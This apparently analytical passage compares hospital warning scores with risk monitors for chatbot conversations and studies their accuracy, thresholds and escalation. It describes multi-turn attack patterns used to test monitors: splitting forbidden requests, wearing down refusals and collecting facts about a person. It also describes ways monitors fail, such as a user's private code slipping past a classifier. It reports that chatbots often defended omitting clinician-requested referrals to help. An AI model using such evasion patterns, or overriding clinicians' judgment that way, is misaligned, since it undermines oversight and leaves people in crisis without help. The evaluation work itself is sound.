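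Outside tests sometimes come close to the developer's own results. Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79 for the Epic Deterioration Index, and Epic reported 0.80. But they found only 0.65 for Epic's first sepsis model, well below Epic's range, and the figure varied from 0.54 to 0.72 within one group of nine hospitals. To learn how well a score works, a hospital usually has to test it on its own patients.

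### Predicting suicide

Clinicians have no vital signs for suicide risk, so they rely on what people say, their past behavior and their records. Suicide prediction is therefore the closest clinical parallel to what many conversation monitors try to do.

Over the past fifty years, researchers have developed many questionnaires and scales that sort patients into high and low risk of suicide or self-harm, and these predict poorly. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies with 35 million records and found that machine learning algorithms were no better than the old scales. The algorithms' AUROCs, from 0.69 to 0.93, were similar to those of ward scores. Specificity was above 90%, but more than half of the people who later died by suicide or came to hospital after harming themselves had been classed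 as low risk. Only 6% to 17% of those classed as high risk went on to do either.

The reason is again how rare the outcome is. The likelihood ratio, here sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, shows how much a high-risk result raises the odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The algorithms had ratios of 6.5 to 9.9. The table uses a ratio of 10, slightly better than any of them achieved, and shows what it would mean for different groups over one year.

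| Outcome | Usual rate | Rate among people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 5% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

In the general population, 999 of every 1,000 people the algorithm flagged would not die by suicide that year. In the last group, two-thirds of the people it flagged for further self-harm would go on to harm themselves again. A company that monitors all its users is monitoring a group much closer to the general population.

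This problem is often hard to see in published results because researchers choose how many cases to include. One of the 53 studies, by Bittar and colleagues (2019), used software to analyse the text of British medical records. It reported a positive predictive value of 61%, but a fifth of its patients had harmed themselves. With the same sensitivity (63%) and specificity (90%), the value would fall to about 11% in a group where only 2% had harmed themselves. Any test of a conversation monitor on a collection with many harmful transcripts needs the same correction.

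Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate to screen people or to decide who gets treatment. Many clinical guidelines already discourage sorting patients by suicide risk, and the review found no good reason to change them. Most of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias, so the true accuracy could well be lower.

### Can a tool help without predicting?

Clinicians may ask about suicide to find patients who need help, rather than to predict deaths. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommends asking every patient over 12 in behavioural health care about suicidal thoughts. Someone who says yes needs help now, whether or not they would have died within the year. On this view, the 83 out of 100 flagged patients in the table's third row who would not die by suicide are not simply mistakes, since all of them have recently been in hospital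 for self-harm and most could probably use support. Holland and Kellett make a similar point about wards when they compare a warning score to a fire alarm.

This defence seems right as long as the tool is used only to give people more help. A false alert does little harm if it leads to a conversation or an offer of therapy, but a great deal if it leads to a police visit or a forced admission. The defence fails completely if a low score is used to justify withholding care, because so many of the people who later come to harm score low.

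Spittal and colleagues therefore recommend that everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm get an assessment of their needs, treatment for any risk factors that can be changed, and proven aftercare. Some therapies reduce suicidal behaviour even when clinicians don't first identify high-risk patients. Clinicians could still use a questionnaire in the assessment as a reminder to ask about things like drinking or isolation, even if they don't score the answers.

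A chat system could likewise offer support to any user who mentions suicide, without estimating how likely that user is to die. Relaxing its safeguards for users with low scores would be much harder to justify.

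## How accurately scores detect risk in conversations

Nobody has outcome records for conversations like those hospitals have for patients, so researchers test monitors against judgements about the text. A conversation usually counts as a true case if researchers generated it to be harmful, or if a psychologist who read it thought someone was at risk. This is like testing NEWS2 by asking doctors to read charts and pick out the patients who look ill. A monitor could do well on such a test and still be poor at predicting who comes to harm.

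### A weighted sum of three signals

The nearest thing to NEWS2 for conversations is the score that Mishra and colleagues built to detect conversational risk accumulation, in which a conversation breaks a policy although each turn passes. After every turn, software updates three signals:

- Topic drift, *D*, compares the user's original purpose with a summary of the conversation so far. The software converts both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures the angle between them. *D* is 0 if they match and 1 if they point in opposite directions.
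- Accumulated disclosures, *A*, measures how much the system has revealed about particular people, organisations and places. Each detail adds between 0.05 and 0.35, depending on how sensitive it is, and a nearly complete profile counts for far more than a few scattered facts.
- The falling refusal rate, *F*, comes from a list of keywords that identify replies in which the system refuses or hedges. The software fits a slope to the last six turns. A value of 0.5 means no change, and a higher one means that the system is refusing less often.

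The score is then a weighted sum:

*R* = 0.35*D* + 0.45*A* + 0.20*F*

For example, a conversation with values of 0.4 for drift, 0.3 for disclosures and 0.7 for the refusal signal gets an overall score of 0.415, just below the 0.45 threshold Mishra and colleagues suggest for a warning.

The score was tested on 1,200 conversations generated by software from templates, each with eight user turns. In half of them, the user either splits a forbidden request into parts that look harmless, gradually wears down the system's refusals, or collects facts about a person that are sensitive in combination. The other half are harmless conversations on matching topics. The table gives the AUROC on the 240 conversations set aside for testing. It also includes results for a model trained on the other conversations and for GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model that read each whole transcript.

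| Detector | Split requests | Worn-down refusals | Collected facts | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.159 | 0.598 |
| Learned model | 0.959 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Overall, the weighted sum was barely better than chance. To catch 90% of the harmful conversations, it would have had to flag two-thirds of the harmless ones. It did very well on two patterns, but on the third it generally scored harmless conversations higher than harmful ones. This happened because the disclosure signal measured how much the system had said about someone, regardless of whether saying it was harmful. The harmless conversations in that group were about famous people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and the software recognised more names and places in them than in the harmful ones, which were about fictional people.

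Adding signals into a total score works only if each signal rises with risk. Doctors have good reason to believe that every sign in NEWS2 does, but here one signal did not in one kind of conversation, and that was enough to make the total unreliable.

Adjusting the weights helped only partly. On a later version of the test with five harmful patterns, the AUROC rose from 0.523 with the original weights to 0.784 with the best ones. But the best ones put 95% of the weight on the refusal signal, so the score hardly combined different signals. The refusal signal is also crude. Mishra and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, on 200 excerpts, and the two agreed on only 11.5% of them.

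### A model that learns the pattern over turns

The learned model, CRA-Net, is a small neural network. For each turn, it takes eight numbers, including the three signals, the length of the reply and the turn number, and it keeps a running summary of earlier turns. Unlike a weighted sum, it can learn that drift matters more when disclosures are also rising.

The model's AUROC of 0.993 came partly from memorising phrases, since the templates contained a limited stock of sentences. When Mishra and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword the sentences and then trained and tested the model again, the AUROC fell to 0.829, and for split requests it fell to 0.42, which is below chance. They then trained a second version with a penalty for learning features that reveal which harmful pattern a conversation follows. This version scored 0.919 with both the original and the reworded sentences.

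Neither version is good at detecting a harmful pattern that was absent from its training data. When the first version was trained on four of the five patterns and tested on the fifth, its AUROC averaged 0.628 and was below chance for two of the five. Mishra and colleagues therefore claim accuracy only for conversations similar to the training data. A patient warning score has the same problem at a new hospital, but the patients there have the same kinds of illness, whereas people trying to get around a chatbot's safeguards can invent new methods.

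### A test that counting turns could pass

The weighted sum did far better on CoSafe, a public collection of 1,800 conversations containing attacks that people wrote to test chatbots, with an AUROC of 0.9999. But conversation length is a confound that could explain this result, because all 750 gradual attacks in the collection have three user turns and the other 1,050 conversations have one. A program that only counts user turns would separate the two groups perfectly.

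Many of the comparison conversations are direct attacks in a single message, so they aren't harmless. This probably explains why GPT-4o-mini, which was used to detect harm, had an AUROC of only 0.659. A test like this can rank a good detector below a bad one. When Mishra and colleagues applied the threshold from CoSafe to 120 ordinary conversations with several turns, the weighted sum flagged all of them.

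Mishra and colleagues found the confound themselves, so they gave every generated conversation eight user turns. Fixing the length makes the test fairer, but the test then can't show what happens to the score over hundreds of turns, where a cumulative method is most likely to raise false alerts.

### Human-written attacks

For a fairer test on real text, Mishra and colleagues compared the 750 gradual attacks from CoSafe with 222 ordinary conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users shared. All have three user turns. The learned models had trained only on the generated conversations. Qwen3Guard, a moderation model from the Qwen team, and Llama Guard 3 received the full transcript.

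| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.997 |
| Learned model, second version | 0.929 |
| Learned model, first version | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.695 |
| Topic drift alone | 0.616 |
| Weighted sum | 0.063 |

Llama Guard 3 scored 0.996 on the generated conversations, so a test on generated text alone would have made it look almost perfect. The learned models did well for their size, but Qwen3Guard did better without any training on this task.

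These figures may not measure how well the scores detect harm. The weighted sum's AUROC of 0.063 means that it rated the ordinary chat as riskier than the attack in almost every pair. Reversing it, so that a low score meant danger, would raise its AUROC to 0.937, higher than either learned model's. But it is implausible that fewer disclosures and less drift make a conversation more dangerous. More likely, the attacks and the ordinary chats also differ in style or subject because they come from different collections, and the learned models may have used some of those differences too.

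A high AUROC also doesn't help if the threshold is wrong. Mishra and colleagues set the threshold on generated conversations, and with it the first version of the learned model caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks and flagged 1.8% of the ordinary chats. The model ranked the conversations fairly well, but it gave human-written text lower scores overall than generated text.

They propose using ordinary conversations to set the threshold instead. They report that with a threshold of 0.492, the second version caught every harmful conversation in the five-pattern test and flagged at most 1% of 1,000 ordinary chats. But they also report that a lower threshold, 0.476, caught 90% of the same harmful conversations and flagged all the ordinary chats. Raising a threshold can never catch more cases, so at least one of these figures must be wrong, unless the 90% was only a target. Even if the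 false-alarm figures are right, they are worrying, because a shift of less than 0.02 in the scores would be enough to go from flagging almost no ordinary chats to flagging all of them.

The figures for Qwen3Guard contain a similar contradiction. The paper reports a 100% false-alarm rate at 90% sensitivity, which is impossible with an AUROC of 0.997.

### Simulated patients and real psychologists

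*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* tests a complete system, in which detecting risk changes the chatbot's next reply. Sword Health developed the system and sponsored the study. Nine of the ten authors work for the company, and the tenth has received a fee from it as a scientific adviser.

The system has three parts:

1. A small language model reads each new user message together with the whole conversation before it, and classifies the message as safe, a risk of self-harm, or a risk of harm to others.
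2. If it finds a risk, GPT-5-chat, a larger model from OpenAI, checks the finding. It is meant to reject figures of speech, academic questions and accounts of past events with no sign of current danger.
3. If GPT-5-chat confirms the risk, the system gives the chatbot instructions for its reply, such as to acknowledge what the person said, express concern and mention a crisis line if the danger is immediate.

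The second check can remove many false alarms with little loss of sensitivity. On one public set of single messages, it cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to under 2%, while sensitivity fell from 88.8% to 87.7%. On a set of Reddit posts about mental health, it cut the false-alarm rate less, from 7.5% to 5.9%, perhaps because posts by troubled people are harder to tell apart.

For the main test, the researchers used language models to create 200 patient profiles from similar Reddit posts and to play the patients. The chatbot was either GPT-5-chat or Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. The conversations produced 662 transcripts, typically with 13 turns. Five licensed psychologists rated them, with at least three reading each patient's conversations. A conversation counted as risky if any psychologist saw a current risk in any turn.

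Of the 400 transcripts in which the system was active, 264 were risky. The system detected 92% of the risky conversations and correctly classified 85% of the safe ones as safe. For single turns, it detected only 57% of the risky ones and correctly classified 96% of the safe ones as safe.

Part of this gap reflects disagreement among the psychologists, who differed by more than one turn on when the risk began in a quarter of the conversations where at least two of them saw a risk. In 55% of risky conversations, the system first alerted at the same turn where the first psychologist saw a risk, and in 2% it alerted earlier. It alerted one turn later in 14% and at least two turns later in 21%, and it missed the risk in 8%. Comparing any system with the earliest of several opinions makes it look slow, but two turns is still a long delay if someone is describing a plan to kill themselves.

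The labelling rule matters here too. Under a majority vote of the psychologists, sensitivity rises to 98% and specificity falls to 70%.

To test whether the system improved the replies, the researchers split each conversation into two continuations when the system first confirmed a risk, and gave the chatbot the instructions in only one. The psychologists rated both without knowing that the study was comparing two versions. According to the researchers' statistical model, the instructions raised the share of conversations in which the chatbot responded properly to the risk from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. Most of the improvement came from a drop in replies that were too weak, such as ones that mentioned a helpline and then moved on. Excessive responses did not clearly become more common.

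This is good evidence that a detection can improve the next reply, at least in simulated conversations. The size of the gain is less certain, because the instructions included many of the same criteria as the rating guide, and because the psychologists agreed only moderately about which replies were proper. They also rated these replies only in risky conversations, so the study doesn't show what happens when the system wrongly flags a safe user as being in danger.

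GPT-5-chat also wrote the patients' background stories, made the second check and served as one of the two chatbots. A model may detect risk more easily in a story it wrote, so the system might do somewhat worse with real people.

### What changes with real users

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. Ash itself is meant to respond to signs of suicide or self-injury, and a separate classifier monitors the conversation. A language model read each whole conversation four times, and clinicians then reviewed conversations that the language model had flagged but the classifier had not.

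The classifier missed 80 confirmed conversations about suicide or self-injury. The classifier and the judge both flagged another 456. Even if all 456 were true cases and the judge missed none, the classifier's sensitivity would have been about 85%. In 77 of the 80 missed cases, the chatbot gave the user crisis resources anyway, so both safeguards failed in the other three.

To test the judge, clinicians who did not know its verdicts read 600 conversations chosen at random. Six, or 1%, contained signs of suicide risk or self-injury. The judge flagged all six, plus five conversations without such signs, which gives it a specificity of 99.2% and a positive predictive value of 55%. Six cases are too few to establish its sensitivity, which could be as low as 54%.

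In the Sword Health test, by contrast, two-thirds of the conversations were risky. If 1% of conversations were risky and the system's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about 6% of its alerts would be correct. A general chatbot would probably have an even lower share of risky conversations than Ash, whose users come to talk about their mental health.

Real users also express themselves in ways that few simulations would include. One Ash user invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how close the user was to acting on them. The user later wrote only in this code, and the classifier didn't flag the messages. Nobody could understand them without the user's earlier explanation, which is a strong argument for monitors that use the earlier conversation.

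### How far careful readers agree

A monitor tested against human judgement can't be more reliable than that judgement. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tests how well chatbots handle simulated patients who may be at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or drugs. Six clinicians rated 151 transcripts. When two of them rated a patient's suicide risk as none, low, high or imminent, they chose the same level 66% of the time. They agreed in 82% of comparisons on whether the chatbot had identified the risk.

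GPT-4o, which scores the benchmark, matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of all items, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the model applies the standard more consistently than individual clinicians do. But the comparison favours the model, because a consensus evens out differences in individual judgement, so a single clinician would probably match it more often than they match a colleague. The team had also used these transcripts to calibrate the model.

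K-Bench has scored 125 configurations of 33 language models, each with the same 200 simulated patients in conversations of up to 20 turns. Their scores for handling risk ranged from 52 to 96 out of 100, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top. Nearly all did well at recognising and judging risk, with an average of 99.8. The average for exploring it was 79.9, because many models failed to ask about things like triggers, past attempts or immediate safety. This also limits monitoring, because if the chatbot never asks whether someone has a plan, the answer won't be in the transcript.

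Vowels and colleagues say they measure how a model responds to the risk a patient expresses and do not predict suicide attempts. The same limit applies to every accuracy figure in these studies. If a person hid a plan and died a week later, the studies would count the case as harmless and score a monitor that passed the conversation as correct. They would also count a person who described frightening thoughts and then recovered as a true case. The first error is especially hard to notice with simulated patients, because they are instructed to reveal what is wrong.

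### Notes that carry over between chats

Most of these monitors keep no information after a conversation ends. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one way to keep the relevant history. A model trained for safety work writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of danger. If a later chat raises a serious concern, ChatGPT can use the notes to choose its response. For instance, a question about medicine doses may look ordinary without a record that the same person talked about suicide the day before.

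The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time but does not publish how long. They are more like a written handover between nursing shifts than a warning score, because they have no running total or threshold that triggers a set response.

OpenAI reports these improvements in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in difficult test conversations. The results for single long conversations come from training the model to use earlier context. The other results come from tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model.

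| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations | 39% | 52% |

Readers can't tell how good the results are without the starting rates. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave most of the dangerous conversations badly handled, or from 60% to 90%. It could also mean a rise of 50 percentage points. OpenAI also chose the test cases for their difficulty, so the results don't show how much replies improved in typical use.

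OpenAI also does not report how often the system writes a note about someone who is not at risk. It found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the notes. This is reassuring about ordinary chats, but it could hide a problem that affects a small group, such as crime novelists. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so at least some contained mistakes. A mistaken note could do more damage than a single false alert, because it could influence several later conversations and the user may never find out why ChatGPT has become more cautious.

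### Why calculate a score if a model can read everything?

In tests by Mishra and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini classified every generated conversation correctly just by reading it, and Qwen3Guard did nearly as well on the human-written ones. One could object that this makes a score unnecessary. Nurses need scores because nobody can examine every patient every hour, but a company can have a language model reread a transcript at any time. The usual replies are that a score is cheaper, faster and easier to audit.

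Using a language model to score risk costs little if the model reads each conversation only once. Mishra and colleagues consider GPT-4o-mini too expensive for wide use, but they estimate that it costs about $0.0003 per eight-turn conversation, or $300 per million conversations. Rereading the conversation after every turn costs much more. In a 100-turn conversation, the model would read 1 turn, then 2, then 3, and so on, for a total of 5,050. At the same price per turn, that comes to about 19 cents, compared with less than half a cent for one reading at the end. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* also points out that rating every turn together with its history would take many more long readings. Reusing some of the work from earlier turns could reduce the cost, but the longest conversations, where gradual risk is most likely, would still cost the most.

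A score can also be slow to compute. The three signals in the weighted sum took 73 milliseconds per turn to compute in an eight-turn conversation and 1.7 seconds per turn in a 128-turn conversation, because the software reprocessed the whole conversation at every turn. Llama Guard 3 read a complete eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds.

*Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a source of readings that needs much less computation. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is as it writes a reply. The paper's method, GAUGE, takes these probabilities for a list of emotional words, averages them over the reply, and measures how closely the result resembles the pattern in harmful replies. This adds only 2–3% to the running time because the model has already done most of the calculation.

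GAUGE had an AUROC of 0.67 on DiaSafety, a set of dialogues in which the harm depends on context, compared with 0.59 for Llama Guard 3. Even the higher score is poor. In a second test, with 299 harmful requests of the kind a child might make, GAUGE let through 6% and Llama Guard 3 let through 97%. But this test didn't measure false alarms, so a detector that blocked everything would have had a perfect score. Park and colleagues warn that GAUGE may rate sympathetic replies as harmful, since a kind reply to a hopeless person contains many of the same sad words as a harmful one. GAUGE also rates one reply at a time, so a monitor would still have to combine its ratings over turns.

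In these tests, GPT-4o-mini classified each conversation only after it ended, which is too late to change anything. But a company could run such a model during the conversation. Sword Health does this with its small classifier, which rereads the whole history at every turn. A score doesn't guarantee an early warning either. In the harmful eight-turn conversations, the first version of the learned model crossed its threshold an average of 1.8 turns before the end.

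The best argument for a weighted sum is that anyone can see why it rose. In a sample record from Mishra and colleagues, a total of 0.61 consists of 0.28 for drift, 0.22 for disclosures and 0.11 for falling refusals. However, this detector hardly worked, and the learned model that did work needs a separate method to estimate which signals mattered. A language model can list the messages it flagged for a reviewer to check, although its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the verdict.

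Unlike a fixed formula, a language model can also give different verdicts on the same conversation. In the first half of the audit by Stamatis and colleagues, the judge model flagged 576 conversations in at least one of its four readings, but 318 of them in only one or two. Requiring three votes out of four made the verdicts more dependable, but the model had to read each conversation four times.

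On present evidence, a model that reads the transcript identifies risky conversations better than a score does. A score could still be useful for choosing which conversations to read in full, much as the small classifier selects what GPT-5-chat checks in the Sword Health system. A score used this way needs high sensitivity above all, because the larger model won't check any conversation the score misses. The learned model's sensitivity of 20.7% on human-written attacks is far too low.

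## Alert thresholds and who responds to them

A score leads to action only if someone has decided in advance which values require which response and who must provide it. For NEWS2, the Royal College of Physicians sets the following thresholds, each with its own response.

| NEWS2 score | Minimum frequency of observations | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine care continues |
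| 1–4 in total | Every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to check more often or call for help |
| 3 for any single observation | Every hour | The patient's own medical team reviews the case and decides whether to escalate |
| 5–6 in total | Every hour | The nurse tells the medical team immediately and asks for an urgent assessment by clinicians trained in acute illness |
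| 7 or more in total | Continuous | The nurse tells a senior doctor immediately, a team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment, and staff consider a move to high-dependency or intensive care |

Staff check a patient more often as the score rises, even before it is high enough to trigger an alarm. If a patient with a score of 0 starts to deteriorate just after a reading, staff may not find out for 12 hours. That delay falls to at most about six hours with a score of 1 to 4, and one hour with a score of 5. More frequent checks also give staff a chance to correct mistakes. If a nurse miscounts a patient's breaths and records a score of 4 instead of 6, someone should count again within six hours.

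Responders at the higher levels have more skill and more time. According to Woolfe Loftus and colleagues, an ordinary ward often has one nurse for six to ten patients. A high-dependency unit usually has one for every two, and intensive care has one for each. Few patients can have that much attention, so the threshold for it has to be high.

Woolfe Loftus and colleagues cite an observational study in which 42% of nursing staff's actions to detect and report deterioration departed from the NEWS protocol. Some staff escalated selectively, so the actual threshold on those wards depended partly on the nurse's judgment. This isn't necessarily careless, given how many alerts are false, but a hospital can't learn the threshold its staff use from its written policy.

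### A threshold of 5 or 6

Moving a threshold by one point can change the results considerably. In *Prognostic Accuracy of Screening Tools for Clinical Deterioration*, Wixon-Genack, Wright and colleagues (2024) calculated the original NEWS for 2,680 adults with suspected infection at a referral hospital in northeastern Thailand. None was yet in intensive care, on a ventilator or on drugs to support blood pressure. About a day later, 100 had died or needed at least one of these.

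| | Threshold of 5 | Threshold of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 89% | 76% |
| Specificity | 54% | 70% |
| Correct alerts | 89 | 76 |
| False alerts | 1,196 | 774 |
| All alerts | 1,285 | 850 |
| Alerts per true case | 14.4 | 11.2 |

A threshold of 6 produced 850 alerts, of which 76 were correct and 774 were false. The published paper mistakenly gives the number of false alerts, 774, as the total.

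Lowering the threshold from 6 to 5 finds 13 more patients who deteriorate and adds 435 alerts, or about 33 alerts for each additional case. The rise in the overall average, from 11.2 to 14.4 alerts per case, understates how many alerts it takes to find those extra cases.

The same threshold can also produce very different alert rates in different places. In Thailand, a NEWS of 5 flagged 48% of patients on a single set of observations. In the Yale comparison, the same threshold raised an alert at some point in only 31.8% of admissions, even though staff scored each patient many times. All the Thai patients had a suspected infection, which tends to raise the pulse, temperature and breathing rate.

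Wixon-Genack and colleagues suggest that a hospital with few staff could use the score to find patients who need less attention. Of the 1,395 patients who scored below 5, only 11 deteriorated (0.8%), compared with 3.7% of the whole group. The true rate among low scorers may be somewhat higher, because the hospital had sent 138 patients home before the follow-up, and the study counted them as deteriorating only if they died within a day. The study also treated missing readings as normal, which can only lower a score.

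### Working out a threshold from costs

Wixon-Genack and colleagues used Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) to choose 5 as the best threshold. But in their figures the index is 0.43 at a threshold of 5 and 0.46 at 6, so by that measure they should have chosen 6.

The index is a questionable guide because it gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. With 100 true cases and 2,580 harmless ones, a missed case therefore counts as much as 25.8 false alerts. That ratio depends on how common deterioration was, not on how much harm each error does.

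A more sensible method is to start from the costs. Let *C*ₘ be the cost of missing a true case, *C*_f the cost of a false alert, and *p* the probability that this patient will deteriorate. Without an alert, the expected cost is *pC*ₘ. With one, it is (1 − *p*)*C*_f. An alert is therefore worthwhile if *pC*ₘ is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*_f, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C*_f / (*C*_f + *C*ₘ)

Among the 435 Thai patients who scored exactly 5, 13 deteriorated, so *p* was 3.0%. An alert for this group is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 32 times as bad as a false alert (422 false alerts divided by 13 extra cases). Suppose a false alert uses two hours of staff time, for a day of hourly observations and a doctor's visit. A threshold of 5 then takes about 65 hours of staff time for each extra patient it finds. Most people would probably think that worthwhile for a patient whose life it might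 save, but the hospital still needs enough staff to provide those hours.

The harm from missing a case is the harm that a timely response would have prevented. If the responders can do nothing for the patient, even a perfect alert is useless. Wixon-Genack and colleagues say it is unclear whether an urgent review helps in their own setting if the hospital can offer little further treatment.

The formula also implies that one threshold is rarely enough. The harm from a false alert depends on the response, so each response needs its own minimum probability. In the earlier table on suicide prediction, a good algorithm applied to the general population flagged people whose risk over a year was 0.1%. Acting on such a flag makes sense only if a miss is at least 999 times as bad as a false alert. That may well be true if the response is to mention a helpline, but it is hard to believe if the response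 is to send the police to someone's home. Among people who had recently had hospital treatment for self-harm, the flagged group had a risk of 17%, so a miss would need to be only about 5 times as bad as a false alert.

The formula is also hard to apply to conversation monitors because it requires a real probability, and most of the detectors described so far produce a rating that nobody has calibrated against what later happened to users. Another difficulty is that a company pays for its reviewers, but the user suffers the harm from a mistaken police visit, and the user or a third party suffers most of the harm from a missed case. A company that counted only its own losses could set quite the wrong threshold.

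### OpenAI's levels of response

OpenAI has described in some detail what it does when ChatGPT conversations look dangerous. The table combines its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) with later announcements. The first two rows come from a post of 30 October 2026, where OpenAI said the new safeguards would start to roll out within weeks.

| Response | What leads to it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
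| More cautious replies | Recent chats contain warning signs of possible violence | Software |
| Ending the chat | The user fixates on violence or on seriously harming someone | Software |
| Human review | An automatic flag on a conversation or account | Software |
| Notice to a parent | Possible acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to the parent's | Trained reviewers, after an automatic flag |
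| Notice to a Trusted Contact | An adult discusses self-harm in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern | Trained reviewers, after an automatic flag |
| Account ban | The user breaks the rules, for example by planning violence with ChatGPT | OpenAI, which also hears appeals |
| Police referral | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | OpenAI, after a deeper investigation |

This resembles the NEWS2 chart in its general design. Responses that take little effort come first and need little evidence, while a person has to judge the case before the company tells anyone outside it. The reviewers read the flagged messages with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour, so they can catch some of what a turn-by-turn check would miss. They can then dismiss the case, act on it, or pass it on for closer investigation. But reviewers see only what the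 automatic systems flag, so the whole arrangement can't be more sensitive than those systems.

A hospital uses one total score to choose among all its responses, but OpenAI has separate responses for people who may harm themselves and people who may harm others. It describes police referrals only for the second group, so a very high risk of suicide leads to a message to a relative or friend, along with ChatGPT's advice to seek emergency help.

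The thresholds are also mostly described in words rather than numbers. One exception, reported in NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026), is for a mild response. The version of ChatGPT for teenagers reminds them to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours. Anyone can check whether ChatGPT follows that rule, but people outside OpenAI can't check how often its reviewers correctly recognise a "serious safety concern", because they don't have counts like those from Thailand, which would need to include the cases that nobody flagged.

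Different products may need different thresholds too. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working to apply its stricter limits on weapons information to anyone it believes is under 18, even when their chats contain no sign of violent intent. The threshold for this group is effectively zero. That may be reasonable when the response is as mild as a less detailed answer, since most teenagers lose little if ChatGPT won't discuss how a weapon works.

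### The chatbot's own reply

The chatbot replies before any reviewer reads the conversation, and for most users at risk, its reply is probably the only response available. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME in October, describes research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

The research is almost certainly *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which has the same finding and appeared the same month. The team, at the data company Scale AI, had clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a clinician approved a list of things a good reply should do, such as recognise the danger, calm the person down, or direct them to a particular service. Three language models judged the final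 replies of 25 chatbots against these lists, deciding each item by majority vote.

The chatbots recognised the crisis fully in 36,337 of the scored conversations. In 35.3% of these, they left out at least one step the clinician had asked for to connect the person with help. The figure was 15.9% for the best chatbot and 69.6% for the worst.

This result is less alarming than it sounds in the headline, because a chatbot could fail by giving an incomplete response. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the failures more closely and found that the chatbot had offered some route to human help during the conversation in 94.5% of them, and had named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77%. If the sample is typical, chatbots that recognised a crisis gave no route to help at all in about 2% of cases, and none in the final reply in about 6%. Some of those in the 6% had mentioned a helpline earlier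 and not repeated it, which counted as a failure.

The chatbots' replies did not get better as the danger grew, a result that bears more directly on thresholds. They met 70.0% of the clinicians' weighted criteria when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was already acting on it. Each conversation had its own criteria, so this doesn't prove that the chatbots replied in the same way at both stages. But hospital managers would worry if a ward's staff did no better with patients who scored 9 than with patients who scored 5.

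On one of the tested services, a filter blocked replies, so users got an empty reply in 7.5% of all conversations. The filter blocked 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. Changing its threshold would not have fixed this, because the filter was evidently responding to the wrong thing. An empty reply is also about the worst response to a person in crisis, yet it would pass a test that only checks for harmful content.

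Chatbots may also disagree with clinicians about how much help a situation calls for. When Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models their own failed replies next to replies that met the criterion they had missed, the models mostly preferred their own. When the missing item was a route to help, 39.4% of their written justifications explicitly defended leaving it out. Length may explain part of the preference, and the study can't show who was right. Someone who has mentioned a bad week may not want a list of phone numbers. But if the models do have a higher threshold than clinicians for recommending outside help, better detection alone won't change what users receive.

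The tests are limited because clinicians invented the users, nearly all the conversations had three user turns or fewer, and longer replies tended to score higher.

### How Trusted Contact works

Trusted Contact lets an adult user of ChatGPT choose one other adult whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be in danger. It began to roll out in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out these steps:

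1. The user names someone in the settings, and that person has a week to accept the invitation.
2. If automatic monitoring detects talk of self-harm that may be a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
3. A small team of trained reviewers reads the conversation.
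4. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or in the app. The message gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in, without any details from the chat.

OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. That is quick for a human check on a service of this size, and comparable to the hourly observations of a patient who scores 5. But it is too slow for someone in immediate danger, and the contact may then take hours to see the message, so OpenAI warns users that the feature is not an emergency service.

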